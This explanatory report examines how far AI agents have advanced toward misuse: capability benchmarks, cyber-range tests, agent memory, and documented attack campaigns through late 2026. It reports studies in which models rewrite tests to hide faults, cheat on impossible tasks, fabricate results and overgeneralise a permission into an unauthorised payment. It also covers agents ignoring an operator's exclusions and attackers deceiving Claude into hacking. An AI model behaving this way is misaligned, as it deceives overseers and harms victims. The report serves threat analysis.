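METR measures the abilities of leading agents by their time horizon. It gives agents tasks that skilled people have also attempted and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The figure was about one hour in March 2025 and has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Those 27 hours are how long the tasks would take a person, and the agent may take much less time.

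The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their exact length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR consistently misjudged how long people take, the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

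Agents also do worse on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These results are well short of a 50% success rate on 27-hour tasks.

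Which figure is more relevant to misuse depends on the crime. An agent can check whether it has broken into a computer, much as it can check its work on a coding task. Running a long scam requires judgement about another person, and the agent may not learn for weeks whether its approach is working.

Starace notes that in the original study, METR's researchers spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the rest. METR therefore treated its results as lower bounds. The rising trend reflects differences in scaffolds as well as in models, though scaffold tuning is unlikely to explain most of a 27-fold increase.

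### Breaking into a simulated company

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI tested how far seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 could get in attacks on simulated networks. In a 32-step attack on a corporate network, with 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and the much newer Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens, which takes no technical skill, improved performance by up to 59%. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps.

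In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, with help from a security company and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The network represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier networks, it has no weakness planted for the models to find.

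AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the research part of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The agents received only the objective, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). They devised and tested their own ideas and built tools when they needed them.

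| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Hiring an expert for that long would usually cost far more.

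A real attacker would face obstacles that AISI removed. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. One of Windows' standard protections was off for technical reasons, and a setup error gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI intended. An outsider would also have to get into the network first. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's statement that the agents effectively began inside it, though without login credentials.

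Real systems have also proved harder than the simulated one. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes its tests on real software and devices. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found serious flaws that the older model had missed, but it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved.

Other features of the test may have led AISI to underestimate what an attacker could do. According to Help Net Security, AISI thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could each improve the agents' results. AISI did not measure how much the agents would help a human attacker.

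The rise from 0% to 100% success on the same network appears to reflect better models. The comparison isolates that improvement only if AISI gave all three models equivalent scaffolds and budgets. But changing the scaffold in the controlled comparisons shifted scores by at most about 28 points, so unequal scaffolds are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

### What the scaffold adds for a malicious operator

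A model can't act without a scaffold, so in one sense all of an agent's additional potential for misuse depends on scaffolding. But anyone has been able to download a simple agent loop for years, so these loops can't explain why agents in late 2026 can do things that agents in 2024 could not.

Better models explain most of that change. Newer models routinely complete some tasks that were once impossible. More elaborate scaffolds typically add around ten percentage points in the broadest comparison and nearly thirty in the most favourable cases, and they can cut costs severalfold. A scaffold's value depends on the model inside it, so no single percentage can show how much of the change is due to each.

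For operators who rely on small private models, however, a good scaffold may determine whether the agent finishes the task at all. This could be temporary. Help Net Security quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh as expecting open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. An operator with enough computing power could then run such a model privately in an ordinary scaffold.

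## Memory and standing instructions

The model is stateless, so the scaffold saves text for later prompts. Without that text, an operator would have to explain a continuing goal again in every session.

### Four kinds of memory

Suppose the shop owner who compared her competitors' prices now wants the agent to check all forty shops every Monday. Four kinds of saved text can reach the model.

| Kind of memory | Example | Who usually writes it | How long it lasts |
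|---|---|---|---|
| Current history | The price pages the agent has just opened | The operator, the model and the tools | Until the session ends or the scaffold shortens it |
| Summary | "28 shops checked, 12 to go" | The model | Until the session ends or a newer summary replaces it |
| Lasting note | "The Mill Street shop posts its prices as a PDF" | The model | Until someone deletes it |
| Instruction file | "Check these forty shops every Monday. Don't contact them." | The operator | Until someone edits it |

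Compaction shortens an agent's long history into a summary. *RECAP* (2026) is a method for training agents on tasks that need such summaries. The model writes a handoff to "another agent" that covers progress, decisions, constraints and remaining steps.

Agents can keep notes and instruction files from one session to the next. Some scaffolds store notes in a database and retrieve only the relevant ones, as in Smallville. In OpenClaw and similar agents, the notes are plain text files that the agent reads and writes directly (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *Remembering More, Risking More*). Coding agents often get their instructions from a file called AGENTS.md, which the scaffold loads at the start of every session.

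### How one instruction keeps working

On the first Monday, the scaffold puts the owner's instruction file into the prompt. The agent spends a long time looking for the Mill Street shop's prices, finds them in a PDF and saves a note about it. A week later, a timer starts a new session. The scaffold loads the instruction file and the note, so the agent goes straight to the PDF. When a new competitor opens in May, the owner adds one line to the file, and every later session includes that shop.

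She wrote the goal once and didn't have to be present when the agent pursued it. The same arrangement would suit a fraudster who wants an agent to look for new victims every day. But mistakes carry over too, so if the agent had noted the wrong shop's PDF, the figures would be wrong every week until someone read the file.

### Copying know-how

The note about the PDF is a small piece of know-how that anyone with a copy of the file can use. Developers save longer procedures the same way, as text files called skills that tell an agent how to do a kind of task and recover from common errors.

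In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested five fairly small models with and without skills drawn from successfully completed harmless tasks. The skills raised success on new harmless tasks by 10.3 percentage points on average. On harmful requests, the share of runs with a forbidden action also rose by 10.3 points.

Skills that matched the harmful request led to forbidden actions in 53.4% of runs, compared with 43.4% for randomly chosen skills and 39.1% for unrelated text of the same length, so a longer prompt doesn't explain the increase. Completed harm rose less, by 6.1 points overall and about 2.4 on AgentHarm, which covers crimes such as fraud. Much of the overall rise came from simulated household accidents, such as putting a phone in a microwave. Ordinary skills therefore seem to help an agent take harmful steps more than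 they help it finish a crime.

Criminals can also write instruction files for agents. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a case from Google's threat reporting in which agents followed prepared text playbooks to carry out scanning and credential theft. Someone who obtained such playbooks could try to repeat the operation without the expertise that went into them, though the playbooks might stop working as targets fixed their weaknesses.

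### Summaries keep the goal and lose the limits

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured what summaries leave out. Their agents had to rebuild existing programs without copying the original, using the internet or submitting work derived from the original. These three rules appeared only in the opening message, so an agent retained them only if its summaries repeated them. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. The goal and the finished work survived, partly because the agent could reread its own files.

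In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to touch roughly six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a case much like Summer Yue's, in which the agent deleted ten emails.

An agent may still follow a rule that its summary omits. But if this pattern holds more widely, it favours malicious operators. Summaries tend to keep the result an operator asks for, such as collecting passwords, and to lose the conditions, which are often ones an honest user added to prevent harm. Malicious operators also set conditions, such as avoiding notice, and a summary can lose those just as easily.

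Whether a rule is lost also depends on where the operator puts it. The scaffold that Salle and colleagues used carries its standing instructions over unchanged, and *RECAP* keeps the original task prompt alongside the summary. A rule in either of those places stays in the prompt even if the model's summary omits it.

### Notes from legitimate work

Lasting notes can cause problems even when nobody has done anything wrong. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The Memory Trap* with five Claude models and GPT-5.6. Each model first did harmless work and wrote notes about it. The researchers then gave it a different job in a new session, where it had either its notes, transcripts of the earlier work, or no memory.

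In one experiment, the harmless work was ten jobs in which a software test failed because it was out of date. The program was correct, so the agent was right to change the test. The agent then faced 50 cases in which the test was correct and the program was broken. Each program was a safeguard, such as an access check, that the agent couldn't edit, so it should have left the test failing and reported the fault. The table shows how often the Claude models instead changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault.

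| Model | No memory | Transcripts | Own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 45% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 1% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 9% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 1% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 5% |

GPT-5.6's rate rose from 36% without memory to 96% with notes. In one case, a broken check gave any unknown user role an administrator's rights. The Claude models hid this fault in 33 of 60 runs with notes and in none of the 15 runs without memory. In 30 of those 33 runs, the rewritten test required the program to let an unknown role delete things, so fixing the check later would have made the test fail.

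The notes also increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, and Fable 5's from 18% to 19%. These rates count unfinished runs as honest. Among finished runs, Opus 4.8's rate rose from 60% to 95% and Fable 5's from 22% to 34%. Part of Opus 4.8's overall increase therefore came from finishing more runs, and the overall rates understate the notes' effect on Fable 5.

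### Errors in writing and errors in applying

An agent can record a broader instruction than the user gave, or apply an accurate record to a situation it doesn't fit. Liang and colleagues found both errors when users waived confirmation for small chores. One user asked Sonnet 4.6 to delete some test results and, when it asked for confirmation, replied "Go ahead, no need to check with me." The model noted that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", which turned permission for one deletion into a general rule. It later sent a simulated $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account in all ten trials with that note, and in none without it.

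A judge model rated 93% of 599 such notes as broader than the user's instruction. But a transcript contains the user's exact words, so an agent that goes too far with only a transcript must be misapplying them. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, transcripts raised the rate of unsafe actions from below 1% to between 10% and 60%, depending on the tasks, while notes raised it to between 35% and 81%. In the software-test experiment, by contrast, transcripts did little harm to any Claude model except Sonnet 4.6, so the notes caused most of the trouble there.

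More careful wording would probably solve only part of the problem. Notes that the judge rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. An operator who finds nothing alarming in the notes can't be sure that the agent will apply them sensibly.

Liang and colleagues deliberately chose later tasks that the notes should not have covered, so their results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The experiments also examined mistakes a model made while working for an honest user, and did not test whether notes make a model more willing to help with a crime.

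### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's departure from its original goal over a long task. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions told it to maximise profit, while messages during the task urged it to favour companies with low emissions. The researchers scored its investments like this:

$$\text{drift} = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{\text{money serving the goal} - \text{money working against it}}{\text{total money}}$$

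The score ranges from 0, when all the money serves the goal, to 1, when none does. An agent with $80 of its $100 in profitable shares and $20 in low-emission ones would score 0.2.

Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its original goal, while the newer models hardly drifted. The researchers then had newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini, with a record of its drifting decisions in their history. Several continued the drift even though their instructions still included the original goal, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to it. An operator who starts a job with a cheap model and then switches to a better one may therefore carry over the cheap model's mistakes.

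Recent agents can keep to a goal for much longer when they face no opposing pressure. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had agents running on four recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, build browser games from written specifications. Runs averaged about 1,000 model calls, and the agents rarely lost track of the goal. They still fell well short of achieving it, with the best configuration scoring 64.7 out of 100 on the games' required functions.

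Standing instructions may be less stable when they conflict with a model's values. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents increasingly broke these instructions when the pressure to do so appealed to a value such as security or privacy. The number of steps also had an effect, but a less consistent one. Models differed too, and Grok Code Fast 1 tended to drift away from privacy. Agents might also drift from a malicious operator's instructions if these conflict with what the model learned in training, but the results don't show that they would.

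### Refusals can become more or less common

A longer history can also change how often a model refuses. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added large amounts of filler text to AgentHarm tasks. One model then refused much more often and another much less. Both also became worse at harmless tasks, so some of the extra refusals may have had little to do with safety.

Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, found that seven open-weight models handled harmful requests safely 9 to 52 percentage points more often after 20 ordinary tasks than at the start of a session. But Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that agents exposed passwords and other credentials more often as harmless notes built up. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, found that a long customer history raised rule violations only slightly in a simulated bank, from 9.6%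 to 11.1%.

These findings are compatible because Sun, Liu and Weng tested openly harmful requests, while the other two studies mostly tested whether agents made mistakes during legitimate work. An agent's past work might make the model more alert to an obvious crime and also give it more information to mishandle. A malicious operator can't count on a long history to weaken a model's refusals.

### The Recon server

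Google's threat report of September 2026 describes an attacker's server that outsiders could view. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*, the server hosted a system called Recon, which looked for targets and managed stolen credentials. The visible files included AGENTS.md, KNOWLEDGE.md, a document on vulnerability research, and folders for OpenClaw and for memory. Soon after Google detected the server, the exposed directory became a dashboard for sorting, checking and managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services.

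The file names suggest that the operator directed the agents much as a software company would, with standing instructions, background knowledge and notes kept between sessions. The dashboard suggests that a person expected to review the results. The names alone don't show how well the agents followed the instructions, how often someone had to step in, or how many of the secrets the agents had collected themselves. Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets.

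Instruction files and agents' notes also help investigators. An instruction file may state the operator's aim plainly, which would be harder to deny than a vague request to "maximize my profit". Notes may list targets, methods and past failures. An operator can delete or encrypt these files, but the agents need to read them while they work. Investigators have to check the notes against other evidence, because an agent's account of its own work may be wrong.

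### Easier to direct, but less reliable

Memory makes agents both easier to direct and less reliable, because the scaffold reuses text in situations its writer may not have anticipated. The operator can state a goal once and change it later with a single edit, but a bad note can affect many sessions before anyone notices. Recent agents seem to keep to their main goal fairly well, but they more easily lose or misapply the limits on how to pursue it. This is a serious problem for an honest company, but less so for a malicious operator, who usually sets fewer limits and so gets more of the benefits of memory with fewer of the drawbacks.

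## How attackers have used agents

Attackers rarely explain how they work, so most information about their agents comes from security companies, AI providers and governments that came across their files or traffic. The Recon server was one of many such finds between November 2025 and November 2026. Over that year, attackers gave agents a growing share of the work, although people still set the aims and often did some of the breaking in themselves.

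### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that the company noticed in mid-September of that year. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks*, the operators targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They misled Claude about who they were and what the work was for. The agent then searched networks, wrote attack code, collected passwords and sorted stolen data.

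Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work human hackers would normally do. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) reports that people stepped in only a few times in each attempt. A small number of the attempts succeeded.

The percentage doesn't measure how much the human work mattered. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* describes that work as several high-level decisions, and the whole operation may have depended on them. Claude also made up some passwords, so the operators couldn't rely on its results without checking them.

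Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese government backed the group. No independent agency had confirmed this when Fox Business covered the story, and China's embassy called the claim "unfounded speculation". If Anthropic is right, the operators were professionals who used an agent to save labour, so the case is poor evidence that an amateur could have done the same.

### People and agents divide the work

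Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a Chinese-speaking attacker had used an agent running on a DeepSeek model. The agent looked for targets, gathered tools and began attacks by itself, but the confirmed breaches came from the attacker's manual work. CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026) reports that more than 460 targets were scanned and at least three organisations were breached.

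Other attackers used an agent both for advice and to carry out attacks. Aur0ra, a Russian-speaking group that steals data and demands a ransom, used the agent in the coding tool Cursor to break into seven companies, according to Meduza's *Reuters* (2026). The agent carried out hundreds of malicious operations. Satter, the Reuters journalist who reported the case, reviewed logs in which the hacker typed terse commands and the agent replied with technical advice, so a person was involved throughout. The group named at least one victim on its website, which usually means the victim hasn't paid.

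In September 2026 Gambit Security, the Israeli company that had exposed Aur0ra, described a more damaging campaign. Mediafax's *Un hacker a spart peste 100 de site-uri folosind inteligența artificială* reports 25 affected companies and at least 600,000 stolen payment card records.

Attackers can also use AI for one part of an attack and do the rest themselves. In May, Google reported that criminals had used AI to write a working attack on a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers didn't know about. The criminals planned to use it against many targets at once. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), they made mistakes in setting it up that probably interfered with this plan, and Google told the maker about the flaw.

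### Hundreds of agents at once

GreyNoise, a company that studies attackers using a network of decoy systems, reconstructed a much larger campaign almost hour by hour. On 31 August 2026 an attacker, probably Russian-speaking, began working on a way into PaperCut, a print-management program. PaperCut's makers had announced the flaws the attacker was using and released a fix four days earlier, so the targets were organisations that hadn't installed the fix.

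The attacker ran a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, without using any of OpenAI's models. Just under four hours after opening an empty workspace, the attacker had control of a real victim's system. The next morning, hundreds of agents began the main campaign and got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. By the end, the agents had broken into at least 440 PaperCut systems at 395 organisations in 48 countries.

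The agents gained full control of the wider network at only 12 of those organisations, or about 3%. The attacker never followed up on many of the break-ins, so this figure isn't a fair measure of the agents' ability. Where the agents did gain full control, they took between 5 and 144 minutes.

The attacker's own decisions included which software to attack and which 28 countries to leave alone. The agents didn't keep to that list. About 20 of the 440 systems were in eight of the excluded countries, including South Africa, Brazil and China, according to GreyNoise's country figures. GreyNoise doesn't know why. If the attacker meant the list to avoid trouble with particular governments, they had reason to want agents that followed instructions more reliably.

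### The campaign run through Cairn

Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched several attackers at work, according to a Reuters account carried in NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*. The attackers were using Cairn, an open-source program that sets AI agents to work on problems. From about 2 October 2026, Fagerland searched the internet for copies of Cairn that their owners had accidentally left open to view, and about two dozen were in malicious use. One operator had stolen a large amount of credit card data, and another was trying to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

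The most active attacker was a Chinese-speaking hacker who began targeting online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan on 25 September. The hacker's instructions outlined some preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters, and the agents did nearly everything else. By the time Reuters published the story, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had succeeded at more than 100.

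Successful break-ins typically took about 23 hours. One hundred would take 96 days one after another, but the agents worked on many sites at once and needed less than a month. They also tried other approaches when one failed. When they found no way through one large company's main application, they looked for other systems connected to the company and, after hours of trial and error, reported getting into one. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, thought this was well beyond a beginner's ability.

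Reuters examined the hacker's Cairn records itself and identified the victims. The home appliance company SharkNinja acknowledged a break-in at a separate site that held only product support information. Deere, which makes farm equipment, said it had responded to the incident and had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive data. Two smaller businesses acknowledged breaches, while the engine maker Cummins was still investigating. Reuters confirmed that real companies were affected, but the total of more than 100 is based mainly on the records and Fagerland's analysis.

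### Why an agent that usually fails can still pay

Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens. Dividing this by 1,200 sites gives about $4.17 per attempt. With 100 breaches the success rate is about 8.3%, or one site in twelve, and the average breach cost follows from the two figures:

$$\text{cost per breach} = \frac{\text{cost per attempt}}{\text{success rate}} = \frac{\$4.17}{0.083} \approx \$50$$

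An agent that fails at eleven jobs out of twelve can still be useful to an attacker, because each failed attempt costs little. The table compares the Cairn agents and a much worse agent with a hypothetical human hacker whose time is worth $50 an hour and who spends one eight-hour day on each site.

| Attacker | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cairn agents (estimated) | $4.17 | 1 in 12 | $50 |
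| Human hacker (invented example) | $400 | 1 in 12 | $4,800 |
| Much worse agent (invented example) | $4.17 | 1 in 1,000 | $4,170 |

The worse agent fails 999 times out of 1,000, but using it to break into a site still costs less than having a person do it. A low success rate would matter to the operator only if each failure used up something valuable, such as money, time or secrecy.

The $50 figure is an estimate, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents*. It covers only tokens, not the hacker's time or computers. Some of the 1,200 attempts may have been unfinished, so the final success rate could be higher.

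A breach does not bring in money by itself. Fagerland thought the hacker wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems to steal money later, and Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, had left the companies. A product support site may be worth nothing to a thief. But at $50 per breach, the hacker would break even if one in twenty eventually brought in $1,000.

The calculation works best for an attacker who doesn't care which companies they breach. A spy who wants one ministry's files can't make up for a failure by trying another target, and a clumsy attempt may alert the ministry. This may partly explain why the Chinese-speaking hacker attacked over a thousand shops while the operators in Anthropic's case attacked about 30 selected organisations.

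### ARTEX, a ready-made attack system

Cairn was a general program that attackers adapted. ARTEX, released in July 2026, was built for penetration testing, which means authorised attacks on a network to find its weaknesses. ARTEX turns the operator's instructions into tasks for several agents. It connects to an external model that the operator chooses.

On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration testing framework, since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. The FBI found that most attackers ran ARTEX with Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheaper ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI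 Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports.

Reports on the alert differ on one of its figures. Infosecurity Magazine says an attack on customers of a backup service gave access to more than 2,250 organisations' accounts. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* says this figure counts attempted sign-ins and warns against treating them as breaches. Attempted sign-ins are the safer reading, because both reports support at least that much.

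The developer withdrew ARTEX in October after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid version remained in circulation. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control pages exposed to the internet. Some of those may belong to legitimate testers.

The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports a faster campaign than the one Fagerland watched. In it, the security company CrowdStrike says that a Chinese group it calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. Without the number of attempts or the cost, nobody can say whether those agents were better than the Cairn hacker's or just more numerous.

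### How much autonomy?

Google's threat researchers wrote in September 2026 that they had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets, but they had already found a case that came close, in which agents followed prepared playbooks to steal credentials. Help Net Security reports that the attacker, working from one organisation's hacked cloud computers, planned, built and carried out the theft in less than six hours and took thousands of credentials. The agents managed the search and fixed faults without help. According to CyberInsider, Google's researchers thought the case mattered for its speed and independence rather than for any new technique.

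Two months later Google changed its assessment. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, described exploit_agent, a system its researchers had found on an exposed server. It used several models to work out which flaws had been fixed by updates to popular web software, and to attack systems that had not installed those updates. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws with no human involved.

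The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in Otto (2026), *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, which describes an attack that AI ran from end to end. The server held data stolen from victims and tools for use after a break-in, so this was more than an experiment. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not say how many organisations were affected. Google also did not establish that an attack written by exploit_agent had produced the stolen data, which the operator could have taken by other means.

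People still made decisions in the attacks described as having "no human involved". The system automated the steps from the release of an update to the attack on a site, but someone built it, connected it to models and paid for them or stole the access. The victims' data suggested a particular interest in French media, entertainment and education sites, which was probably a person's choice.

Whether exploit_agent was the first of its kind depends on the definition. In July, the security company Sysdig had described an extortion attack and said that nobody gave the agent a command between the first break-in and the ransom demand. According to Fidelis Security, when one login failed, the agent found a working fix in 31 seconds. Google's September statement covered only what Google had seen, so it doesn't contradict Sysdig's account.

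Symantec, another security company, obtained the instructions for an agent designed for an even broader range of malicious tasks. Symantec's researchers had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The agent was designed to run on other people's models, and a scaffold has to send its instructions to whichever model it uses, so the decoy received the full set. The agent had about 74 tools, and its instructions authorised up to 100,000 malicious actions without human approval, including finding targets, stealing data and using victims' computers to generate cryptocurrency.

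According to Infosecurity Magazine, the decoy recorded these instructions but didn't run the tools. Symantec therefore learned what the operator wanted the agent to do, but not whether the agent could do it. An instruction to take 100,000 actions is easy to write, but the agents in earlier cases often failed at much smaller tasks.

### What investigators can and can't see

Many of these cases came to light because an attacker or an agent was careless. The security research group OALABS found the clearest example. A hacker who had compromised 14 companies with Claude Code and Codex left logs of more than 1,000 sessions on a victim's server, according to it-daily's *How a Non-Expert Hacker Compromised 14 Companies Using Claude and Codex*. The server's operator discovered the logs and passed them on.

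| Case | Targets tried | Breached | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code | About 30 | A small number | Anthropic noticed the activity |
| DeepSeek agent with manual break-ins | 460+ scanned | At least 3 | The agent exposed its own working files |
| Aur0ra | – | 7 | The group left a server unsecured |
| PaperCut | – | 395 organisations | GreyNoise was already tracking the attacker's server |
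| Cairn hacker | 1,200+ | 100+ | The hacker left the control page open |
| OALABS case | – | 14 | The hacker left logs on a victim's server |
| exploit_agent | – | Not disclosed | The operator left a server exposed |

In five of the seven cases, investigators learned about the operation through files or controls that someone had left open, so these cases probably overrepresent careless attackers. An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately and deletes the logs may never appear in such a table, so the true number of attacks is likely to be higher than the number on public record.

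The agents' success rates are harder to establish, because some of the evidence comes from the agents' own reports. Amazon's decoy systems captured records from ARTEX agents in October and early November, but Amazon could not verify what the agents claimed to have done elsewhere, according to IBTimes UK. This caution is reasonable, because METR found faked tool results among the agents that attacked Hugging Face. AI-written attacks also often fail. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits for those flaws appeared online that did not work, and defenders had to check each one.

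The companies that report these cases also have products to sell. NDTV notes that Google promoted its defensive products alongside its findings. Anthropic's disclosure was embarrassing because the attackers had used its own model to do the damage, but it also advertised the model's capabilities. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, praised Anthropic's openness and asked how it had identified the attackers as Chinese-backed.

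Commercial interest is more likely to affect how companies describe their cases than the numbers they report. A company has an incentive to call its case the first or a turning point, and several did. Inventing 395 organisations would be harder, especially since GreyNoise worked with other firms to notify them. The best-supported cases have confirmation from a source with no commercial interest in them, as when Reuters identified the Cairn victims or the FBI issued its alert. Even then, "breached" can mean anything from a foothold on a print server to the loss of a company's records.

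### Do agents lower the skill needed?

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new, and believed good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

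Most of the other evidence also suggests that attackers using agents rely on known techniques. Google's analysts wrote that the mechanics of the intrusions were unchanged, and Symantec found no new technique in the agent it captured. Attackers exploited PaperCut flaws that already had a fix. A possible exception is Google's count of 22 zero-days in use in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025, but this count doesn't show whether AI found any of them.

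The FBI and Symantec both say that agents lower the skill an attacker needs. This is compatible with the NCSC's view, because agents can help less skilled attackers use techniques that experts already know, even if they introduce no new ones.

The OALABS case is the best evidence that agents help people with little skill. The hacker compromised 14 companies, and the researchers judged that AI had made up for the hacker's lack of technical expertise. The logs record what the hacker asked for and what the agents supplied, which makes this judgement more credible than one based on the damage alone.

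The other operators seem less likely to have been beginners. The attackers in Anthropic's case may have worked for a government. The PaperCut attacker's server had been involved in attacks on several other companies' products since early July, and the attacker built a test network before attacking real ones. Even the Cairn hacker's short instructions included preferred tactics, which suggests some knowledge of hacking. The attacker described by Unit 42 had to finish the successful break-ins by hand.

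Attackers who download ARTEX or Cairn also benefit from the expertise of whoever wrote it, without having that expertise themselves. They still have to set up the software, get access to a model, avoid getting caught and make money from a breach. The hackers who left their servers open were evidently bad at some of this, and agents seem to have helped them more with breaking in than with these other tasks.

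In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a study for Anthropic, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined a year of attackers' use of AI. They question the usual assumption that attackers' technical sophistication or range of techniques is a good guide to how dangerous they are. In 67% of the 832 cases analysed, hackers used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malicious software, according to Inc.'s *AI Is Changing How Cyber Attacks Happen* (2026). This fits the idea that an agent can supply sophistication its operator lacks, but we can't tell from a count of people who used AI how many would have failed without it.

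The NCSC's view of the attacks is therefore correct, and the FBI's view probably holds for some of the attackers. Agents have clearly made break-ins faster and cheaper for people who already knew how to do them. There is good evidence from at least one case that they also let a non-expert carry out ordinary break-ins. Nobody has shown how many people have become attackers as a result.

### Fraud

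There is less public evidence of agents running whole frauds than of agents breaking into computers, perhaps because an agent gets feedback much more slowly from a fraud. Criminals clearly use AI for parts of their frauds, though.

In December 2025 the FBI warned about criminals who used AI-generated voices and text messages to impersonate senior American officials and ask victims for money transfers, copies of personal documents or introductions to other people. National Law Review's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025) describes impersonations going back to 2023. The alert did not indicate that an agent was choosing the victims or carrying on the conversations, and a human fraudster with a voice generator could have done all of it.

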